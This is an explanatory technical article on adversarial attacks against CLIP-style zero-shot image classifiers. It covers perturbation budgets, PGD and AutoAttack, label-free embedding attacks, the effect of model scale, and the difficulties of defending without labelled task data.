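# Adversarial robustness of zero-shot vision-language classifiers when the defender has no labelled task data

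## What is a zero-shot image classifier, and what do attacker and defender each know?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of several categories. Most classifiers learn a fixed list of categories from labelled examples, so adding a category means collecting more labelled pictures and training again. With a zero-shot classifier, the user instead types in the category names, and the model sorts images into them without labelled examples of the task. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021.

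In nearly all neural networks that classify images, a change too faint for a person to notice can switch the answer, and CLIP is highly vulnerable to this. An attacker can find such a change by computing how the output depends on each pixel. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps giving correct answers when someone makes such changes on purpose. For ordinary classifiers, the standard remedy is to train on attacked images with their correct labels. The operator of a zero-shot classifier usually has no labels for the task, since doing without them was the reason for choosing such a model.

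### How CLIP picks a class

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and text into vectors of the same length called embeddings. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the two encoders together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). How well an image and a text fit is measured by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

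The training is contrastive. At each step the encoders receive a batch of N matching image-text pairs, which makes N² possible combinations. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. With a batch of 32,768 pairs, each image has one right text among 32,768 candidates, and vice versa. Radford and colleagues first tried training the model to predict the words of each caption. They found that matching texts to images improved accuracy on ImageNet (a benchmark of 1,000 object categories) about four times as efficiently as predicting which words the caption contained.

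Classification reuses this matching process. The user writes each class name into a prompt, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder embeds the prompts. The extra words help because web captions are rarely single words and because a class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has separate classes for the crane that is a machine and the crane that is a bird. In experiments by Radford and colleagues, the default prompt raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over class names alone, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different prompts added another 3.5 points.

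Write $f(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$ and $g(t_k)$ for the embedding of the prompt for class $k$, both scaled to length 1. The cosine similarity is then the dot product $s_k = f(x)\cdot g(t_k)$, and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(s_k/\gamma)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j/\gamma)}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest $p_k$, which always has the largest $s_k$ too. The temperature $\gamma$ sets how sharply the probabilities react to small differences in similarity. CLIP learned $\gamma$ during training, and Radford and colleagues capped $1/\gamma$ at 100, so $\gamma$ could not fall below 0.01.

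Take a picture of a cat and three classes. The similarities below are invented, and $\gamma$ is 0.01.

| Class | Similarity | Probability | Similarity after an attack | Probability after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.27 | 95.0% | 0.25 | 26.8% |
| dog | 0.24 | 4.7% | 0.26 | 72.7% |
| fox | 0.21 | 0.2% | 0.21 | 0.5% |

Dividing the first column by the temperature, 0.01, gives 27, 24 and 21. A softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs, so we can subtract 27 from each and take the exponentials of 0, −3 and −6, which are 1, 0.050 and 0.0025. Dividing each by their sum, about 1.052, gives the probabilities. Without the temperature, the same similarities would have produced 34.3%, 33.3% and 32.3%, with the cat barely ahead.

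In the last two columns, an attacker has altered the picture so that its similarity to "cat" falls by 0.02 and its similarity to "dog" rises by 0.02, which is enough to make the model classify it as a dog with some confidence. The prompts and their embeddings are unchanged. Radford and colleagues describe the prompt embeddings as the weights of a linear classifier that the text encoder generates on demand. The boundary between two classes is therefore a flat surface in the embedding space, and the attacker has to push the image's embedding across it.

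The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of that dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images. It did much worse on specialised images such as satellite photographs.

### How large a change, and how to score the result

Any classifier fails if the attacker may swap the whole picture for another, so researchers limit the change. Let δ be the perturbation, the array of numbers that the attacker adds to the image. The perturbation budget ε is the largest δ the attacker may use, and a norm says what "largest" means. Two norms are common:

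$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one.

Common image files store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which software rescales to between 0 and 1. An L∞ budget of 1/255 therefore lets each value move one step up or down, the smallest change the file can store. For example, a value of 120 can become 119 or 121. With a budget of 4/255 it can range from 116 to 124, and with 8/255 from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range.

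The same ε allows very different changes under the L∞ and L2 norms. The L∞ limit applies to each colour value separately, so the attacker can change every value by the full ε. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual input size for CLIP, has 150,528 colour values, and an attack at ε = 1/255 may shift them all by that amount. The L2 limit applies to the image as a whole. Shifting all 150,528 values by 1/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.52, and an L2 limit of that size would also let the attacker take two colour values from 0 to full brightness and leave the rest unchanged.

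Most experiments with CLIP use the L∞ norm. *TAPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, while *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) goes up to 32/255, about an eighth of the full pixel range. People would probably often notice a change that large.

Clean accuracy is the percentage of unattacked images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage of images it labels correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget. Calculating either requires the true labels, which researchers have because they test on labelled benchmarks, even when the defender they have in mind would have no labels.

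Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, measured the accuracy of undefended CLIP on 16 datasets, with and without an attack. It averaged 61.51% on clean images. The attack was ten steps of PGD (projected gradient descent), which repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the model's error. Average accuracy fell to 2.70% when the attack could change each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range, and to 0.09% when the limit was 4/255.

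A robust accuracy figure is an upper estimate, because a better attack may find perturbations that the first one missed. In the TAPT experiments, Wang and colleagues found an average robust accuracy of 4.5% on 11 datasets at 1/255 under 100 steps of PGD, but 0.1% for the same model under AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks. A weak attack can also make robustness appear to differ between datasets. In *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, Fu and Zhang (2026) report that undefended CLIP kept 14.7% accuracy under attack on Caltech101, a dataset of common objects, and 1.0% on photographs of pets, although its clean accuracies were close (85.7% and 87.4%). This gap probably reflects their ten-step PGD attack rather than a real difference in robustness, because AutoAttack reduced accuracy on both datasets to 0.0% in the TAPT experiments.

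### What each side has

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The threat model in the TAPT paper closely matches the case where the defender has no labelled task data. The attacker knows the model's full architecture and parameters, uses them to compute gradients, and alters the test image before the model receives it. The defender owns the model and may deploy any defence, but has no training data or annotations from the task. *TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which extends the TAPT defence, uses the same threat model.

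Malik and colleagues add the attacker's goal, which is to get any wrong answer at all. In symbols, the attacker looks for

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)$$

where $y$ is the true class and the loss $L$ grows as the model gives $y$ less probability.

An attacker can usually know every parameter of CLIP, because OpenAI published the weights and code under a permissive licence and anyone can download them. Developers then build on the encoders without changing them. Malik and colleagues list classification, image retrieval, object detection and segmentation among the uses, and Wang and colleagues point to medical image analysis and robotics. An attacker who correctly guesses that a service runs a public CLIP model can compute the target's gradients from a downloaded copy, without breaking into anything. One altered image may also cause errors in several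 applications that share the encoder. Assuming this much knowledge is less realistic for private models, including a CLIP encoder that the operator has retrained without releasing the new weights.

How much an attack matters depends on what the classifier is used for. Sorting everyday photographs is a more realistic use of the zero-shot classifier itself than autonomous driving or medical diagnostics, which Fu and Zhang name as fields where the vulnerability matters. Those uses seem premature because Radford and colleagues found the classifier weak at detecting tumours and at judging the distance to the nearest car. Xing and colleagues also measured 52.02% clean accuracy on a two-class tumour dataset, about the same as random guessing.

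The table lists what each side has.

| | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, often by download | Yes |
| Class names | Yes | Yes, and chooses them |
| Prompts | Usually yes | Yes, and chooses them |
| True label of the attacked image | Yes | No |
| Unlabelled test images | The images under attack | Each image as it arrives, perhaps already altered |
| Surrogate data (from outside the task) | Available, seldom needed | Yes, for example ImageNet |
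| Perturbation budget in use | Chooses it | Unknown |
| Knowledge of the defence | None or full, depending on the study | Yes |

Xing and colleagues mention earlier work that assumed an attacker who has the model but doesn't know the user's prompt wording. Keeping the wording secret protects the defender only to the extent that it is hard to guess, and many users will have kept some version of "a photo of a".

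The attacker knows the true label because it is the attacker's own picture, and a person can see that it shows a cat. This is the biggest difference between attacker and defender in the table, since the attacker can use the label in the loss while the defender has to infer it. Yet withholding the label from the attacker would hardly help the defender. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that attacks at 4/255 that used no labels still cut undefended CLIP's accuracy from 63.9% to 0.1% or less.

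Surrogate data is the defender's main substitute for labels. The TAPT and TAME defences both rely on statistics precomputed on ImageNet, because OpenAI never released CLIP's own training data, which would have been preferable. Otherwise, the defender has only the incoming image and doesn't know whether anyone has tampered with it. As Malik and colleagues stress, the defender doesn't know the attack's perturbation budget either, so a correction of the right strength for a 1/255 attack may be far too weak for the next image.

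### Two meanings of "white-box"

Studies differ most on the last row of the table, where they use "white-box" in two senses. A white-box attacker can see inside the system, whereas a black-box attacker can at most send it images and see the answers. This distinction is clear for plain CLIP. But when the defender adds a test-time defence, which acts when an image arrives, the system includes both the model and the defence, and "white-box" can mean that the attacker knows only the model or knows both.

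Malik and colleagues spell out the weaker meaning. Their attacker has the encoders' weights and gradients, the prompts and the class names, but does not know the defence's settings or even that there is a defence, so the attack is defence-unaware. They note that six earlier test-time defences faced the same kind of attacker. Xing and colleagues, whose defence is one of the six, describe an attacker with full access to the deployed model but not to the user's operations at test time, and *FPT-Noise* (2025) makes the same assumption.

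In the stronger meaning, the attacker also knows the defence and designs the perturbation to get past it, which is called an adaptive attack. Xing and colleagues list adaptive attacks among the limitations of their work, because research on conventional classifiers had already found that such attacks can circumvent test-time defences. TAPT and TAME assume that the attacker knows the "target model's architecture and parameters", but do not specify whether these include the prompts that the defence adapts for each image.

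The two meanings coincide when the defence is entirely in the model's weights. Adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training on perturbed images, produces a new encoder, so an attacker who has that encoder also has the defence. This makes some published comparisons uneven. At 1/255, Xing and colleagues report an average robust accuracy of 39.17% for their test-time defence and 26.54% for TeCoA, a fine-tuned CLIP. The attack on TeCoA used TeCoA's own weights and so took its whole defence into account, while the attack on the test-time defence used plain CLIP and ignored the defence. The 13-point lead may be real, but we can't tell from these two numbers.

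There is a reasonable case for studying the defence-unaware attacker. Someone who prepares images against the public CLIP weights and spreads them online won't know which systems will process them or what defences each operator has added. The assumption that the attacker doesn't know the defence is much harder to justify when they have a specific target, because Malik and colleagues and Xing and colleagues have both put the code for their defences online, where the attacker can read it.

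## How does an attacker with the model's weights find a damaging perturbation?

Whether or not the attacker knows about a defence, the attack begins with a search on the model itself, for the perturbation within the budget that maximises the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true class $y$:

$$L_{\text{CE}}=-\log p_y$$

In the earlier example, the attack lowered the probability of "cat" from 95.0% to 26.8%, which raised the loss from 0.05 to 1.32.

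Because the image encoder is differentiable, an attacker with the weights can calculate, for all the colour values at once, whether raising or lowering each one would increase the loss. Trying perturbations one by one would be infeasible. Even if each of the 150,528 colour values could only go down one step, stay the same or go up one step, there would be $3^{150{,}528}$ versions of the picture.

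### Projected gradient descent, step by step

PGD starts from the original image or from a random point within the budget. With random starts, an attacker whose first run fails can try again from another point.

The attacker passes this image through the encoder and computes the gradient of the loss. The prompts stay the same throughout, so the text encoder has to run only once and its embeddings are constants from then on. With respect to the image embedding $f$, the gradient has a simple form:

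$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial f}=\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big(\sum_k p_k\,g(t_k)-g(t_y)\Big)$$

This direction points away from the prompt for the true class and towards an average of all the prompts, weighted by their current probabilities. For the cat picture, the weights are −5.0 for "cat", +4.7 for "dog" and +0.2 for "fox". The attack therefore moves the picture towards "dog", the closest competitor, although the attacker never named a target. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, then carries this direction back through the encoder's layers to give one number for each colour value.

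PGD keeps only the signs of these numbers. Colour values with a positive gradient go up by a step size α, and those with a negative gradient go down by α. If a value is now more than ε from the original, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the permitted range. This is the projection in the method's name. Values below 0 or above 255 also return to the nearest valid one. In the notation of *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), slightly simplified, the whole update is

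$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big)$$

where $\Pi_\epsilon$ stands for the projection. Suppose a colour value is 120, the budget is 4/255, the step size is 1/255 and the random start happens to put the value at 122. After three positive gradients in a row it has moved to 123, then 124, then 125, and the projection returns it to 124. If the next gradient is negative, it goes to 123. With smaller steps, values land between whole numbers, and an attacker who has to deliver an ordinary image file must round them at the end.

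The attacker then recomputes the gradient at the new image and repeats the step, usually between 10 and 100 times in studies of CLIP. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack increases the loss. A single step with α = ε is an older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes less computation but is weaker.

PGD also takes little compute. In the timings from *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, CLIP took 3.37 milliseconds to classify an image on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Computing a gradient takes roughly three times as long as a forward pass, so ten steps should take about a tenth of a second.

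### Why such faint changes are enough

A rough calculation shows how little influence each colour value needs to have. Let $m(x)=s_y-s_j$ be the gap between the similarity of the true class and that of some wrong class $j$. The model prefers $j$ once $m$ is negative. Let $h_i$ be the derivative of this gap with respect to colour value $i$, on a scale where 0 is dark and 1 is full brightness. For a small perturbation,

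$$m(x+\delta)\approx m(x)+\sum_i h_i\delta_i$$

To shrink the gap as much as possible, the attacker makes every term of the sum negative and as large as the budget permits, which means setting $\delta_i=-\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(h_i)$. This is also why PGD steps use the sign of the gradient. The gap then shrinks by $\epsilon\sum_i|h_i|$, or $\epsilon\,d\,\bar h$ if $d$ is the number of colour values and $\bar h$ the average size of the derivatives. To close a gap of 0.05 at ε = 1/255, the attacker needs

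$$\bar h=\frac{0.05}{150{,}528/255}\approx 8.5\times10^{-5}$$

With a derivative of this size, raising one colour value from its minimum to its maximum would change the gap by less than 0.0001. The damage comes from 150,528 tiny effects that all change the gap in the same direction. At 4/255, an average derivative a quarter as large is enough.

This calculation is a linear approximation, so it treats the gradient as constant. A real encoder's gradient changes as the image changes, so PGD keeps recomputing it. The calculation gives the average derivative an attack would need, but it doesn't show that CLIP's derivatives are that large.

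Random noise of the same size is nearly harmless because its signs are random, so most of the small effects cancel. If all the derivatives have the same size, the typical change in the gap is smaller than the attacker's by a factor of $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, about 388. If an attacker's perturbation could close a gap of 0.05, random noise of the same size would typically change that gap by about 0.0001.

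Xing and colleagues' measurements on CLIP ViT-B/32, whose image encoder is a base-size vision transformer (ViT) that cuts images into patches 32 pixels wide, are consistent with this. Random noise of up to 4/255 left average accuracy on the 16 datasets at 61.61%, almost the same as on clean images, whereas PGD with a budget of only 1/255 cut it to 2.70%.

On the two-class tumour dataset, CLIP does no better than guessing on clean images, and its accuracy under attack at 1/255 was 0.08%. Accuracy can fall this far below chance because the attacker knows the correct labels and can make the model choose the wrong class for nearly every image.

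The accuracy that remained at 1/255 was mostly on datasets of everyday objects, with 14.67% on Caltech101 and 11.0% on STL10. On Stanford Cars, where the classes are 196 models of car, accuracy was 0.02%. The calculation suggests that similar cars are easier to confuse because their prompts have nearly the same similarity to a photograph, which leaves the attacker a smaller gap to close. Similarity between classes can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell to 0.74% on CIFAR10, which has only ten fairly distinct classes.

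The perturbations consist mainly of fine texture. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* split CLIP's gradients by spatial frequency, where low frequencies correspond to broad shapes and shading and high frequencies to edges and grain. It found strong gradients well into the middle and high frequencies. An attack confined to low frequencies needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255, and it left visible waves in the image. Fine texture therefore suits an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, and PGD produces it without an explicit frequency constraint.

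### Margin and targeted losses

Cross-entropy is convenient but can leave an attacker stuck, because its gradient shrinks as the model becomes more certain of the true class. CLIP's temperature of 0.01 makes this happen quickly. If the true class leads a competing class by 0.2 in similarity, the competing class has a probability of about two in a billion. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient is enough, but limited numerical precision may round it to zero.

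A margin loss avoids the problem by working on the similarities directly:

$$L_{\text{margin}}=\max_{j\ne y}s_j-s_y$$

This is positive exactly when the model is wrong. For the cat picture, it was −0.03 before the attack and +0.01 afterwards. Because the formula has no softmax, its gradient does not shrink toward zero when the model is confident.

Carlini and Wagner made this kind of loss well known with an attack that searches for a small perturbation and a wrong answer at the same time, instead of fixing the perturbation budget in advance. They tested it on defensive distillation, which trains a classifier to be so confident that the usual gradients almost vanish. Earlier work had claimed that this defence cut the attack success rate to 0.5%. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), the new attack succeeded every time, with or without the defence.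 The defence had made the gradient of one loss almost vanish but left the decision boundary about as easy to cross as before.

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class $t$ and maximises $s_t-s_y$ or the probability of $t$. This suits an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as having a banned item classified as a toy. It is also useful to an attacker who would accept any error, because an untargeted attack may waste steps as the closest competing class changes, while a targeted attack pursues the same class throughout. The attacker can try several wrong classes in turn and keep whichever attempt works.

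The choice of loss makes almost no difference against undefended CLIP at a budget of 4/255. The experiments in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* included attacks on the match between image and text as well as targeted attacks, each in PGD and AutoAttack versions, and accuracy was 0.0% in every case. (For the targeted attacks, this figure counts the correct answers lost. The attacker may have hit the chosen class less often than that.)

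### What APGD and AutoAttack add

The attacker has to choose a step size for PGD, and a bad choice makes the model look more robust than it is. If the steps are too small, the attack ends before the image reaches the edge of the budget, and if they are too large, the image jumps back and forth over the best point.

APGD (Auto-PGD) adjusts the step size automatically, so the attacker only has to decide how many steps to run. It starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks at set intervals whether the loss is still rising. If the loss is no longer rising reliably, APGD halves the step size and continues from the image with the highest loss so far. Each step also carries over some of the previous step's movement, which reduces zigzagging.

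Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from two versions of APGD and two other attacks. One version of APGD maximises cross-entropy, and the other is targeted and uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides a margin by the spread among the highest scores. In its untargeted form, the DLR for the cat picture divides the lead of "cat" over "dog", 0.03, by the difference between the highest and third-highest similarities, 0.06. The ratio is 0.5 at any temperature, so rescaling the model's outputs can't weaken the attack. The other two attacks are FAB, which searches for the nearest point where the answer changes, and Square, which alters square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. Square doesn't use gradients, so it can find adversarial images for a model whose gradients mislead PGD. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

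These additions matter most for models that have some defence. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences that involve no randomness. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, they obtained a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight.

The full AutoAttack set is slow to run, and many CLIP studies run only part of it. For example, *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "AutoAttack" to mean 50 steps of the targeted APGD attack.

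### Attacking the embedding without a label

All the losses so far use the class prompts and the true label. An attacker can do without both by pushing the image's embedding as far as possible from where it started:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big\|_2$$

Xing and colleagues trace this attack to *Robust CLIP* (2024). The formula's only reference point is the embedding of the clean image, which the attacker computes with the image encoder. The formula doesn't include classes, so the attacker doesn't need to know their names, how the prompts are worded or even that the system classifies images. The rest works as in PGD, except that a random start is now essential, because at δ = 0 the distance is at its minimum of zero and there is no useful gradient.

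Moving the embedding affects classification because the class prompts are fixed points in the same space. The gap between the true class $y$ and a wrong class $j$ changes by the dot product of the embedding's displacement with $g(t_y)-g(t_j)$, so

$$|\Delta m|\le\big\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big\|_2\cdot\big\|g(t_y)-g(t_j)\big\|_2$$

Suppose two prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.8, which puts their embeddings 0.63 apart. To close a gap of 0.03 between the image's similarities to the two prompts, the attacker must move the image embedding by at least 0.03/0.63, or about 0.05. Even a longer move might leave the answer unchanged, because it could run parallel to the decision boundary.

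That rarely happens in practice. Label-free attacks at 4/255 left undefended CLIP with 0.1% accuracy or less. Attacks that used labels did no better, but only because there was almost no accuracy left to remove at that budget. At 1/255, ignoring the label may well make the attack weaker.

Leaving out the prompts also has an advantage, since a perturbation computed against one wording may be less effective against another. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked images from six animal classes by lowering their similarity to "a photo of a" plus the class name. That similarity fell for every image, but similarity to longer descriptions written by a language model fell for only 64.8% of them. When measured with a method that also compares separate crops of the image, similarity fell for only 28.6%.

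These numbers measure how often the similarity to the true class fell, not how often the model gave a wrong answer, and cropping changes the image as well as the text. They therefore don't show how much protection richer prompts provide. An attacker can also adapt easily, as Zhang and colleagues do by attacking the average of many descriptions, and the label-free attack avoids the issue.

The label-free attack also suits someone who doesn't know how a system will use the encoder. *Task Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, 2025) compared attacks on a specific task with attacks on the encoder's internal representations. The task-specific attacks did the most damage to the task they were computed for but little to others, while a single image from an attack on the representations could cause errors in several applications.

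### Does a larger or newer model resist better?

CLIP ViT-B/32 is a small model from 2021, and its vulnerability might be limited to early models. Larger versions of CLIP are more accurate on clean images and might depend less on fine texture. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* compared ViT-B/32 with ViT-L/14, whose image encoder has more than three times as many parameters, under ten steps of PGD at 1/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent without any defence.

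| Type of dataset | ViT-B/32, clean | ViT-B/32, attacked | ViT-L/14, clean | ViT-L/14, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 76.7 | 4.0 | 83.7 | 4.0 |
| Fine-grained classes | 71.8 | 0.3 | 84.2 | 0.3 |
| Scenes | 38.8 | 0.4 | 45.3 | 0.2 |
| Specialised images | 35.9 | 6.6 | 46.8 | 0.3 |

The larger model was 6 to 13 points more accurate on clean images but no more accurate under attack. Its lower score on specialised images is probably an artefact of the test. Xing and colleagues measured an average accuracy of about 0.8% for ViT-B/32 on the same four datasets, also with ten attack steps at 1/255.

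Making the model even larger doesn't help either. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, tested ViT-L/14 and two larger models from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains models in the same way as CLIP. The largest, ViT-g/14, has an image encoder of about a billion parameters. In order of size, the models' ImageNet accuracy was 76.4%, 77.2% and 77.8% on clean images, but 0.0% for all three under the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack at 2/255.

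Evidence suggests that scale helps against cruder changes. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on random perturbations, geometric masks, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. The share of correct answers that became wrong fell by about 3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data and by about 13 for every tenfold increase in model size. Some of the best results came from SigLIP and SigLIP 2, newer Google models that replace CLIP's softmax over the whole batch with a separate yes-or-no classification for each image-text pair.

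But these changes were the same for every model, not aimed at a particular network using gradients. Scale can make a model better at handling unusual images while leaving it just as vulnerable to an attacker who can calculate the most damaging direction in which to change an image. Zimmerli and colleagues also set no limit on the size of the change, so their results are weak evidence about robustness at a budget of 1/255.

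SigLIP's robustness to gradient attacks is less certain. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery* (2026) compared targeted attacks on six encoders, including SigLIP. At every budget, SigLIP scored about the same as undefended CLIP and far from the four adversarially trained encoders. However, the score measured whether the attack brought the target itself into the image, not classification accuracy. *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested SigLIP as the image encoder for a language model that answers questions. SigLIP did slightly better than CLIP there at 8/255, but the advantage shrank as the attacks got stronger. Neither study gives SigLIP's zero-shot classification accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack. It is probably close to zero, because SigLIP's training, like CLIP's, does not penalise sensitivity to small, well-aimed changes.

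Further training on perturbed images makes models of the same size much more robust. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested versions of their three encoders trained this way. Under the same attacks at 2/255, these kept 47.6%, 48.4% and 41.8% accuracy on ImageNet. The largest model scored lowest, possibly because its training used smaller batches.

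## What does a defender lose by having no labelled task data?

In the standard form of adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images, every step uses an image's correct label. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, write it as a min-max problem. With the label $y$ made explicit, it is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

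Here θ is what the defender can adjust, either all the weights of the image encoder or only a learned prompt, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over labelled images of the task. The inner maximisation is an ordinary attack, such as PGD, that the defender runs against their own model. The outer minimisation adjusts θ so that the model classifies the attacked images correctly. Each adjustment makes the old perturbations out of date, so the defender computes new ones for the next batch.

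The defender needs the label $y$ in both steps, first to compute a perturbation that makes the correct class less likely and then to know which class the model should have predicted. Outside the formula, labels also let the defender choose settings, such as how strong a correction to apply, and measure whether the finished defence works.

### What can stand in for the label

Labels are easiest to replace when generating training attacks. The defender can look for the perturbation that moves the model's output furthest from its output on the clean image, instead of one that lowers the probability of the correct class. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) do this in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The label-free attack on CLIP's embedding works the same way.

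For fitting the model, the answer depends on where the errors come from. When a model gets an attacked image wrong, either it was already wrong on the clean image or the perturbation changed its answer. Therefore

$$\text{error under attack}\;\le\;\text{clean error}+\text{share of images whose answer an attack can change}$$

The last term contains no label, so a defender can reduce it by training on unlabelled images. It is often the larger term. Uesato and colleagues cite an adversarially trained model with 87% clean and 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so 13 points of its error were there before the attack and the attack added 41. In Xing and colleagues' results for undefended CLIP at 1/255, the error averages 38 points before the attack, and the attack adds 59.

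But training a model to keep its answers also preserves the wrong ones. If an encoder kept all of CLIP's answers and no attack could change them, its robust accuracy would equal CLIP's clean accuracy, which varies by dataset. The table splits the errors that Fu and Zhang report for undefended CLIP under ten-step PGD at 1/255.

| Dataset | Error on clean images | Error added by the attack |
|---|---|---|
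| Pets | 12.6 | 86.4 |
| Food101 | 16.1 | 83.2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 57.4 | 42.6 |
| FGVC Aircraft (aircraft models) | 79.9 | 20.1 |

On pets, a perfectly stable CLIP would be a good classifier. On aircraft it would still be wrong four times out of five.

Settings are harder to choose without labels. For example, Wang and colleagues' TAPT defence has a weight α. At 0 it pulls the image's statistics towards those of clean images, and at 1 towards those of a robust model. Setting α too low may reduce robustness, and setting it too high may reduce clean accuracy. A defender with labels would try several values and keep the best.

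Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, tested label-free ways of making such choices. They used seven methods that adapt a classifier to incoming images, and the images had natural or artificial shifts, such as blur and noise, rather than attacks. One method, TENT, adjusts the model to lower the entropy of its predictions, which means making them more confident. On CIFAR100-C, a set of corrupted images in 100 classes, the accuracy of TENT depended on how they chose its settings:

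| How the settings were chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lowest entropy on the test images | 5.32% |
| Labelled images from the original training domain | 59.93% |
| Labelled images from another corrupted dataset | 59.56% |
| 100 labelled test images | 59.17% |
| All test labels | 60.16% |
| No adaptation at all | 53.55% |

Selecting by lowest entropy did so badly because a model that confidently puts every image in the same class has almost no entropy. No label-free rule consistently matched selection with test labels across the five datasets. MEMO, the only method insensitive to the selection rule, resets the model after every image, so errors can't build up. TAPT also resets its prompt.

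For a zero-shot defender, these results support tuning on labelled surrogate data such as ImageNet. It is less certain that the chosen settings will work under attack because, unlike blur, an attacker may adapt to the defence.

 

The defender can set some thresholds without labels. To set a detector so that it wrongly flags 5% of clean images, the defender needs images known to be clean, but not their classes. The defender can then attack the same images, again without using labels, and count how many the detector catches.

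Measuring robust accuracy is the one use of labels that has no full substitute. A defender can attack unlabelled images and count how many answers stay the same, but a classifier that always answers "cat" would get a perfect score. Suppose 90% of answers stay the same. If clean accuracy is known to be 60%, robust accuracy must lie between 50% and 60%, but if clean accuracy is unknown, the defender knows only that robust accuracy is at most 90%. Labelling 100 randomly chosen images would be enough to estimate either accuracy to within about 10 percentage points.

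### Why robustness can take more data

Labels might also matter because robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning. Schmidt and colleagues suspected this because adversarial training on CIFAR-10 produced a network that resisted attacks on nearly all its training images but only 47% of test images.

They studied the question in a simple model with two equally likely classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. An "image" is a list of $d$ numbers, equal to $y\mu$ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The vector μ has length $\sqrt d$, so its entries have a typical size of 1, and the learner doesn't know it. The noise is much larger than the entries of μ, with σ proportional to $d^{1/4}$. A natural way to learn from $n$ labelled examples is to average them with their signs:

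$$w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i$$

The classifier then predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, give its exact error under attack:

$$\text{robust error}=Q\!\left(\frac{\mu\cdot w-\epsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

$Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$, $\mu\cdot w$ is the average lead of the correct class, and $\sigma\|w\|_2$ is how much that lead varies between images. As in the earlier linear calculation for CLIP, the best attack reduces the lead by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $w$.

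For example, when $d=10{,}000$, σ = 5, ε = 0.25 and every entry of μ is 1 or −1, typical values are roughly as follows.

| Labelled examples | Average lead | Attacker's reduction | Spread of the lead | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,170 | 2,550 | 53% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 7,330 | 1,840 | 7% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 5,380 | 1,350 | 0.03% |

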